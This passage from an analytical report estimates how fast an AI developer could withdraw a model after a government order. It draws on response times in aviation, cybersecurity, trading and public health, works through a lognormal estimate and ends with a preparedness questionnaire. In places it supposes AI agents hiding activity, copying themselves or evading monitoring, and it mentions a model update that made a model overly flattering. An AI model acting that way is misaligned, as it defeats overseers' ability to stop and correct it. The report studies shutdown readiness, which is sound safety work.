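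As in the OpenAI cases, the response time depends on the starting event. The United States took three times as long as China to ground the plane when measured from the second crash, but nearly the same time when measured from the first (135 days to China's 133). After the first crash, Lion Air's, FAA analysts estimated that the worldwide fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The analysts had been asked to forecast crashes, and there seems to be no forecast from that time of how long regulators would take to act after another one.

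A later case shows how much one regulator's decision time can vary. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded similar planes the next day, although nobody had died. The agency had probably learned from 2019. Its decision was also easier, because the hole was obvious and airlines could inspect the other planes and return them to service within weeks. The 2019 grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Officials did not know it would take that long, but they knew that grounding a manufacturer's newest model would be expensive, and Boeing's chief executive had told President Trump by phone that the plane was safe.

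A list of groundings leaves out warnings that did not lead to one. The Lion Air crash would be missing from such a list if the second plane had not crashed, and the 132 days that followed without a grounding would not have counted as a delay. An analyst who wants to know both how often and how fast regulators act has to start from a list of accidents.

### Federal orders to patch or disconnect

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect vulnerable systems. In the spring of 2020, SolarWinds customers began installing updates to Orion, the company's network management program, in which hackers had hidden malicious code. Nobody noticed until December. On the night of Sunday 13 December, the day the tampering became public, CISA told agencies to disconnect the software and to report by noon on Monday that they had done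 so. Detection took around nine months, while CISA's decision and the time it gave agencies to comply together took about a day.

In the second case, CISA took three weeks to order agencies to disconnect vulnerable products, but gave them only about two days to comply. The software company Ivanti disclosed on 10 January 2024 that hackers were exploiting flaws in its remote-access products. CISA ordered agencies to apply temporary protections on 19 January. On 31 January, after attackers had found ways around those protections, it ordered agencies to disconnect the products by the end of 2 February. CISA had good reason to hesitate, since staff used these products to reach their agencies' networks remotely.

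CISA's deadlines set the longest time agencies were supposed to take. The best official figures on whether agencies met them come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix any critical flaw that government scans found in their internet-facing systems. The auditors reported in 2020 that agencies had fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 such flaws (69%) on time over four years. Compliance reached 87% in 2017 and later fell, which officials blamed on a 35-day government shutdown.

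These figures put 30 days at roughly the 69th percentile, but they don't show whether the remaining flaws took 31 days or a year. They also cover only flaws visible to an internet scan, and agencies may have been slower with systems inside their networks.

Orders seem to speed up repairs. In 2021 CISA began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, with a deadline for fixing each. The deadlines bind federal agencies and are only advice for everyone else. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, reported in 2024 that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet them. Some of that gap may reflect differences in staffing or equipment.

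A deadline, such as 30 days, reflects how long officials think agencies ought to take, and none of these deadlines was a forecast of how long they would take. CISA could learn more from each directive if it also asked agencies beforehand how long they expected to need, then compared their answers with the actual times.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Nobody can issue a directive until somebody finds the problem. The security company Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for its clients, reports that the median time intruders spent in a network before anyone detected them fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024.

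| Who raised the alarm, 2024 | Median days undetected |
|---|---|
| The victim's own staff | 10 |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 26 |
| The attacker, usually with a ransom demand | 5 |

Defenders have improved since 2011, but part of the fall in the median comes from the growth in ransomware, because ransomware gangs announce themselves. The figure of 26 days is more relevant to intruders who want to stay hidden, though it is still too short because it includes only break-ins that somebody eventually found. Mandiant's clients also had to be able to hire an investigator, so the data leave out small organisations that never learned of an intrusion or dealt with it alone.

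### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, took about 45 minutes to stop a software fault, even though it was losing its own money and had every reason to hurry. Before the market opened, a technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the last one. When trading began at 9:30 am, an obsolete function on that server kept sending out orders. Knight made some four million trades in response to 212 customer orders and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

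The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, described the response in an October 2013 order. Knight's staff had to find the cause while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. The firm had no adequate written procedure for such an incident.

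The 45-minute count also starts after the first sign of the fault. From about 8:01 am, an internal system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Counting from the first email gives a response time of about 2 hours 14 minutes.

Knight took 45 minutes to stop software on eight servers that it owned, even though it didn't have to wait for a regulator, weigh a legal challenge or choose between its own interests and the public's. Even a firm that wants to stop may need longer than its executives expect if nobody has prepared a way to shut the system down without first finding the fault.

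Knight's 45 minutes is poor evidence of how long firms typically take to stop faulty software. Firms that stop it within seconds rarely appear in a regulator's order, so nearly all the famous cases are slow ones. Knight also had no reason to publish an estimate beforehand of how long it would need, and an executive who had thought about the question would probably have fixed the procedure.

### Seven days, one day, seven days

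Health officials have a more systematic record. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* defines the 7-1-7 target for a country as seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one day to notify the public health authority responsible for acting, and seven days to complete the early response. The first period starts when the outbreak emerges, a date investigators must work out afterwards. The last period ends when officials have completed every applicable early response action, so it includes both the time to decide and the time to carry out the decision.

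Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation that promotes the 7-1-7 target, examined 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* covers 42 events from October 2021 to December 2022, some of which may be among the 41.

| Part of the target | Five countries, 41 events | Uganda, 42 events |
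|---|---|---|
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 52% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 74% |
| Early response complete within 7 days | 49% | 45% |

Close to half of detections and responses met the one-week target, so the median detection took slightly less than a week and the median response slightly more. A planner would most want to know how long the slow half took, but neither table row shows this.

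In Uganda, 10 of the 42 events (24%) met all three parts. If the parts were unrelated, multiplying the share of events that met each one would give 17%, or about seven events. The difference could mean that districts that detect outbreaks quickly also tend to respond quickly, but a difference of three events could easily be chance.

In Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, detection took much longer than the early response. The outbreak, one of the country's worst in recent years, emerged on 5 August, according to slides from IANPHI (2023), an association of national public health institutes. Health workers detected it on 17 September and notified the authorities the same day, and officials completed the early response on 26 September. The slides give the detection time as 46 days, but the dates are 43 days apart. Based on those dates, detection took 83% of the time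 from emergence to the completed early response. Officials missed their own seven-day limit for the response by two days, but a faster response would have saved little time compared with finding the virus a month earlier.

The five-country study also examined the causes of the delays. Of the 41 obstacles to detection it recorded, 25 were in clinics and hospitals, where staff might see a patient without suspecting an outbreak. Obstacles to notification and response were most common one level up, in districts and provinces. Faster access to national government money helped speed up some responses. An organisation that measured delays only at its headquarters would miss most of these problems.

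Thailand has by far the largest set of results, from a study of 1,415 outbreaks between January 2024 and June 2025 that the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* summarises. For diseases that Thailand classes as dangerous, officials met the notification target in 95% of outbreaks and the response target in 99%. They did much worse with vaccine-preventable diseases, and no outbreak in a hotel met the full target. The researchers blamed patients who sought care late, doctors who did not recognise the disease and agencies that coordinated poorly. The same health service can evidently be fast or slow depending on how seriously people take the first report, so a national average would be a poor forecast for either kind of outbreak.

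Records of this kind still omit undetected outbreaks, including those that died out. Countries also choose cases differently. Thailand's study includes every outbreak recorded in the period, while Uganda's combined 13 events that had gone before a national task force with 29 less serious ones. Response teams in Uganda collected the times themselves, and may have worked faster because they knew they would have to present them. Countries also decide what to share. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* encourages them to contribute case studies and findings, and an article in Global Health NOW (2026) promotes the target with examples of countries that contained outbreaks successfully. An analyst who relied on those examples would expect faster responses than the tables support.

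The target's three numbers are goals, and the published results compare each outbreak with those goals, not with a forecast. Health ministries could easily add forecasts. If a district officer, on the day of each notification, gave a median and a 95% quantile for the response time, Thailand alone could score hundreds of forecasts a year, far more than the number of seed questions in any study Colson and Cooke tested.

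## Which estimates transfer to AI, with a worked estimate

An analyst estimating how fast a company would carry out an AI shutdown order has only one order to study, from June 2026, and a handful of incidents, mostly at OpenAI. Most of the numbers will have to come from other fields, some of which have far more data. Thai health officials, for example, timed 1,415 outbreaks in 18 months. Each field has to be judged stage by stage, because it can be a good guide to one stage of a response and a poor guide to the next. Records of agencies disconnecting software can help estimate how long engineers need to cut off a model, but not how long an executive takes to agree to it.

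### Six tests for a borrowed time

An analyst can ask six questions about each stage:

- Does the source time the same stage? The one-day notification target for outbreaks covers a warning on its way to the authorities, so it is no guide to how long an instruction takes to reach a cloud provider.
- Was the trigger equally clear? In the Halden simulator, every crew whose indicator read "open" closed the valve in time, and no crew whose indicator read "closed" did.
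- Did the responders have similar authority and practice? Reactor operators can shut down the plant without asking anyone, and they rehearse.
- Would a false alarm have cost them as much? Mileti and Sorensen argue that false alarms don't make people ignore later flood warnings, especially if officials explain what happened. A developer has more to lose, since Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for 18 days.
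- Did a similar number of parties have to act? Knight Capital owned all eight of its servers, while an AI model may run on several companies' machines.
- Could the thing they were stopping adapt? Erosion does not speed up because engineers are watching it, but an AI agent may hide its activity or copy itself.

The table applies these tests to a hosted model, one that runs only on servers belonging to the developer and its cloud providers. An estimate transfers strongly if it passes all or nearly all of the tests, partially if it fails one or two in ways an analyst can allow for, and poorly if it fails several or measures the duration of a different stage. These grades are judgments, and another analyst might move some of them up or down by one.

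| Stage | Nuclear control rooms | Dams | Aviation | Cybersecurity | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Poor: alarms cover known faults | Poor: erosion does not hide | Poor: a crash is obvious | Partial: intruders also hide, but agents may work faster | Partial: early cases also look ordinary, but a virus cannot falsify records |
| Confirm | Partial: crews also face misleading readings, but know their plant well | Partial: experts also have to convince outsiders, but can show photographs | Partial: regulators also weigh incomplete evidence, but can inspect wreckage | Partial: staff search similar logs, but few cases give a time for this stage | Poor: the 7-1-7 target does not time it separately |
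| Decide | Poor: a written procedure settles most choices | Partial: officials also fear a false alarm, but lose no revenue | Partial: a grounding also stops a company's product, but the power is well established | Partial: disconnecting also disrupts work, but the orders go to government agencies | Poor: the response target combines deciding with doing |
| Pass on | Poor: the crew shares a room | Partial: prepared messages would help both, but counties must reach thousands of people | Partial: familiar channels are fast, but AI companies have few of them | Partial: officials know which agencies to tell, but a developer may not know every reseller | Poor: the notification target times warnings |
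| Carry out | Partial: crews rehearse, but work at one site | Poor: residents have to leave home | Poor: planes have to land anyway | Strong: engineers also disconnect systems and revoke access | Poor: the work is medical |
| Verify | Partial: instruments show the result, sometimes wrongly | Poor: the studies time departures, not checks | Poor: radar shows any plane still flying | Partial: scans find exposed systems but miss hidden ones | Poor: the target ends with the early response |

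Only one of the 30 comparisons is strong, and it rests on little data. CISA gave federal agencies a day or two to disconnect products, and Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its own software, but neither figure shows how much such times vary. That comparison's rating would fall from strong to poor if outsiders held the model's weights, because engineers would no longer control every copy.

An AI company can also make itself more like the fields with good data on response times. Nuclear decision times transfer poorly because AI executives have no procedure specifying which readings require a shutdown. If a developer wrote one and let the duty officer act on it without further approval, nuclear control-room times would become a partial guide to how quickly the developer would decide.

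### How much similarity is enough

Estimates from other fields may still be useful for AI, despite the differences. O'Brien and colleagues drew on cybersecurity for their framework for withdrawing AI models, but they list several ways AI is harder: automated systems can fail rapidly, advanced models may evade standard monitoring, and a company that withdraws its model as a precaution may lose ground to a less careful competitor. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* adds that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

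These objections are serious, but each applies only to particular stages. Evasion makes it hard to apply detection times from other fields to AI, and missing thresholds and competition make it hard to apply decision times. None of them changes how long an engineer needs to revoke access keys on servers her company controls. They justify rejecting many of the comparisons in the table, but not all of them.

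The opposite view is that any reference class, however rough, beats unaided judgment. Its best support is *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), which found that experts predicted decisions better when they worked from similar past conflicts. Green's *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* found that experts without such a method did little better than novices. *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary from the operations research society INFORMS, reports that 28% of 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, that gap could be chance, but it gives an analyst no reason to trust an expert just for sounding certain.

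But the experts in these experiments chose their own analogies for their similarity, and did best when they had two or more and knew the closest one first-hand, so the results don't show that any reference class would work. The experts also predicted which decision people would make, not how long they would take.

A reference class that looks close can still produce a wrong estimate. The FAA took one day to ground the 737 MAX 9 in 2024, whereas its 2019 grounding of the MAX came 135 days after the first crash. Both cases involved the same stage, agency and manufacturer, but in 2024 the trigger was clearer and the grounding cost less. An analyst who ignored those two tests could have been wrong by more than four months.

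### Widening a borrowed distribution

A distribution of response times borrowed from another field reflects only the variation among that field's cases. AI cases may typically be slower or faster, so the analyst has to widen the distribution.

Suppose security teams take a median of 2 hours to cut off access to a system, with a 95% quantile of 10 hours. The spread σ is then 0.98. Suppose also that the analyst is 95% sure that the AI median lies within a factor k of the borrowed one. Since 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle, the extra spread is

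τ = ln(k) / 1.96

and the wider distribution has

σ²(new) = σ² + τ²

As AI cases arrive, the analyst can move the median towards them. If n independent cases have the same spread σ, then on the logarithmic scale the median should move a fraction

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

of the way from the borrowed median to the typical AI time, which here means the geometric mean of the n cases.

| Transfer | Suggested k | New 95% quantile | w after one AI case | w after five |
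|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.5 | 10.4 hours | 4% | 18% |
| Partial | 3 | 12.8 hours | 25% | 62% |
| Poor | 10 | 24.7 hours | 59% | 88% |

If five AI withdrawals typically took 4 hours, the estimated median would rise from 2 hours to 2.3 for a strong transfer, 3.1 for a partial one and 3.7 for a poor one. A poor transfer is still usable as a placeholder because a few real AI cases will largely replace it. The values of k are suggestions, and an analyst should try others.

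When several cases come from one company, n should be the equivalent number of independent cases. Censored cases require a fuller calculation than the formula above. Widening the estimate does not correct a known bias, so if the borrowed times come from drills, the analyst should first lengthen the median, as the nuclear regulator's panel did when it doubled demonstrated times, and then widen the result. The chance that a response never ends needs a separate estimate.

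### A worked estimate

In this hypothetical example, an agency orders a developer to withdraw a hosted model from all outside users. Staff have already confirmed which model is involved, and nobody outside the developer and its cloud providers has the weights. The response time runs from when the developer receives the order to the last successful outside request. The agency wants to know the chance that the response time is at most 12 hours.

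If the company complies, its lawyers review the order before its engineers remove the model. If it contests the order, the model keeps running while the case goes to court.

| Quantity | Median | 95% quantile | σ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review, if the company complies | 1 hour | 6 hours | 1.09 | 1.8 hours |
| Technical removal, if the company complies | 2 hours | 10 hours | 0.98 | 3.2 hours |
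| Whole response, if the company contests | 10 days | 60 days | 1.09 | 18.1 days |

Adding the two medians for a company that complies gives 3 hours, which is too short. Adding the 95% quantiles gives 16 hours, which is too long if the stages are independent, because both rarely run badly late in the same case. Means do add, and so do the variances of independent stages. For a lognormal time with median m,

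mean = m e^(σ²/2)

variance = mean² × (e^(σ²) − 1)

The means add up to M = 5.0 hours. The variances are 7.5 and 16.7, so their sum is V = 24.2. The lognormal curve with this mean and variance has

σ² = ln(1 + V/M²) = 0.67

median = M / √(1 + V/M²) = 3.6 hours

Its spread σ is 0.82, its 95% quantile is about 14 hours, and 93% of responses finish within 12 hours.

The sum of two lognormal times is not exactly lognormal. *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) traces this matching method to a 1960 paper by Fenton and reports that it works well near the centre of the distribution, but that the upper tail needs a different match. *On the Approximation of the Sum of Lognormals* (2015) considers its accuracy in the upper tail acceptable. *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) warns that the method can be rather inaccurate when there are few terms or the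 spread is large. Both conditions hold here, but adding the two distributions numerically, without assuming a shape for the total, changes the median and the 95% quantile by only a few per cent and still gives 93% within 12 hours.

If the company contests, only 0.3% of responses finish within 12 hours. With a 90% chance of compliance, the overall chance is

0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.003 = 0.84

and with a 50% chance of compliance it is 47%.

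| Chance of compliance | Stopped within 12 hours | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 3.6 hours | 14 hours |
| 90% | 84% | 4.0 hours | 10 days |
| 50% | 47% | About 22 hours | 40 days |

A 10% chance of a court case hardly changes the median, but it raises the 95% quantile from 14 hours to 10 days. An agency that looks only at the median could miss almost all of the effect of the company's decision.

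### If the stages are not independent

Late legal reviews and late removals probably tend to occur together. Lawyers and engineers both respond more slowly to an order that arrives on a holiday, and if the lawyers can't tell which versions of a model an order covers, the engineers won't know which ones to switch off.

In the extreme case, the slowest legal review always goes with the slowest removal, the second slowest with the second slowest, and so on. Mathematicians call such times comonotonic, and *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables* (2026) builds its approximations on this idea. The quantiles of comonotonic times add, so 16 hours, which was too long for independent stages, is correct in this case. The middle row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two times.

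| Link between the stages | Median | 95% quantile | Within 12 hours | Over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 hours | 14 hours | 93% | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 3.3 hours | 15 hours | 92% | 1.5% |
| Comonotonic | 3.0 hours | 16 hours | 91% | 2% |

Correlation shortens the typical case but lengthens the bad ones. It lowers the chance of finishing within 12 hours by at most two percentage points but doubles the chance of taking more than a day, so it matters most to an agency planning for the worst cases.

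The two stages may also overlap, because engineers can prepare the removal while the lawyers are still reading. If the stages overlapped completely, the response would take only as long as the slower one, and the chance of finishing within 12 hours would be 96%. The actual gain would be smaller, because no company would cut off every customer before its lawyers had finished.

### Why the compliance decision matters more

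If the developer halved every technical removal time by buying better tools, the chance of a stop within 12 hours would rise from 84% to 88%, assuming a 90% chance of compliance. Even if review and removal were instant, the chance of a stop could not rise much above 90%. By comparison, raising the chance of compliance from 50% to 90% adds 37 percentage points to the chance of a stop within 12 hours.

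The evidence about compliance is also far weaker, because it consists of one company obeying one order. If an analyst starts by treating every compliance rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, that single case gives an estimate of 67%, with a 95% range from 16% to 99%. The chance of a stop within 12 hours could then be anywhere from 15% to 92%, a wider range than any plausible error in the engineers' times would produce.

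Company statements help only a little in narrowing the estimate. In its statement about the June order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It thought the order failed that standard but obeyed it anyway. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not made the order public. A clear statute might make a company less inclined to contest an order, or might be easier to argue about in court.

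Companies can change voluntary promises before anyone tests them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports on a review for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. This is a reason to give old promises less weight in a forecast, but it doesn't show that the companies would defy an order, because the pauses were voluntary.

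With a shorter deadline, the speed at which engineers can remove the model matters more. If the harm would be irreversible after two hours, a company that complies stops the model in time in only about 22% of cases. At 90% compliance, the overall chance of stopping it in time is 20%. Halving the removal times raises that chance to 35%, a gain of 15 points, while raising compliance from 50% to 90% adds only nine. An agency should therefore set its deadline before deciding whether to pay for better shutdown tools or seek stronger legal powers.

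### Where June 2026 falls on the curve

Anthropic received the order 4 hours 37 minutes before Willison (2026) made his last successful request to Fable 5, so its response took at least that long. This lower bound is the 62nd percentile of the hypothetical distribution of response times for a company that complies.

This unremarkable result does not validate the invented inputs, because one case cannot distinguish them from times twice or half as long. The case would fall at the 29th percentile if every time in the example were doubled and at the 87th if every time were halved, and neither result would be surprising.

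The separate stages fit less well than the total. Anthropic took up to 3 hours 40 minutes to announce that it was complying, and Willison lost access at least 57 minutes later. If the announcement marked the end of legal review, that stage could be as slow as the 88th percentile and the removal as fast as the 22nd. The company may have taken longer to decide than the example assumes, or its engineers may have started work before the announcement, but only Anthropic's records could confirm either explanation.

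### A preparedness questionnaire for AI actors

Needham and colleagues use a questionnaire about preparation to estimate warning delays at dams. AI actors need a similar questionnaire, because many organisations don't know how long they would take to respond. In early 2026 ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 of them (*Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026*, 2026). Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour (*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 2026). But only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly (ISACA, *The AI Security Gap*). So at least five in eight of those who believed they could stop within an hour had no such process. Most of these organisations presumably use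 AI rather than develop it, but developers' staff may be overconfident too.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI developers on whether they could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and whether they had tested this in the past year. Zhipu AI and xAI said yes to both. OpenAI wrote its own answer, saying that it could roll models back rapidly and citing its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. None of the three ticked the option for a full live emergency drill. A rollback is also easier than the shutdown in the worked estimate, because customers still have a model to use. The 12 hours is an upper limit, not a measured time.

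The questions below follow Mileti and Sorensen's checklist for emergency managers, with additions for AI. It includes written triggers, a substitute for anyone who is unavailable, legal authority, a procedure for nights and weekends, and as few decision-makers as possible. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the questions about contracts and replacement services.

| Question | Stage | Proof to ask for |
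|---|---|---|
| **For developers and cloud providers** | | |
| Which events require a shutdown unless someone shows that the alarm is false? | Confirm, decide | The written triggers |
| Who can order a shutdown at 3 am on a Sunday, and how many others must agree? | Decide | The duty roster and the result of an unannounced call |
| On what grounds would you contest an official order, and who would decide? | Decide | Past responses to orders, and any changes to earlier commitments |
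| Who else runs the model or holds its weights? | Pass on | A current list, with round-the-clock contacts |
| Do your contracts let you cut customers off at once, and what would hospitals use instead? | Carry out | The contract terms and a tested replacement |
| Can you cut off one group of users without cutting off everyone? | Carry out | A test for each group an order might name |
| How long did your last withdrawal or drill take, from instruction to last successful request? | Carry out | Automatic logs, including failed attempts |
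| How would you find a copy that was still running? | Verify | A test with a deliberately hidden copy |
| **For governments** | | |
| Which agency can issue the order, and who signs it outside office hours? | Decide | The legal authority and the duty roster |
| Where would a warning from a company or its staff arrive, and how soon would someone read it? | Detect | The result of a test message |
| Would your order name the model versions and users it covers, and give the evidence? | Pass on, carry out | A draft order |

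Where a warning would arrive matters for employees as well as companies. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, worried staff at an AI developer do not know whom in government to contact. In September, OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to an inbox that officials checked once a day.

An analyst should use the answer about contesting an order, along with the company's incentives, to judge the chance of compliance, not to estimate response time. The other answers can help the analyst choose a faster or slower distribution for each stage. Nobody yet knows how many hours a "yes" saves, because no one has compared such answers with actual AI shutdowns.

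After a real shutdown, the same organisations should answer a second set of questions. The interview form in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Oroville USACE Warning Project* is a good model. Interviewers ask when officials first learned of the danger, whether they needed political approval and how long that took, when they decided, how long the message took to go out, and whether anyone had written it beforehand. The answers are much more useful if a computer recorded the times. In the same project's list of messages, the first one addressed directly to people in Yuba County is a Facebook post from 7:40 pm, but Sorensen and Mileti put the county's first public message at 5:33 pm. Depending on which is right, the county took an hour and a half or more than three and a half hours to warn its residents.
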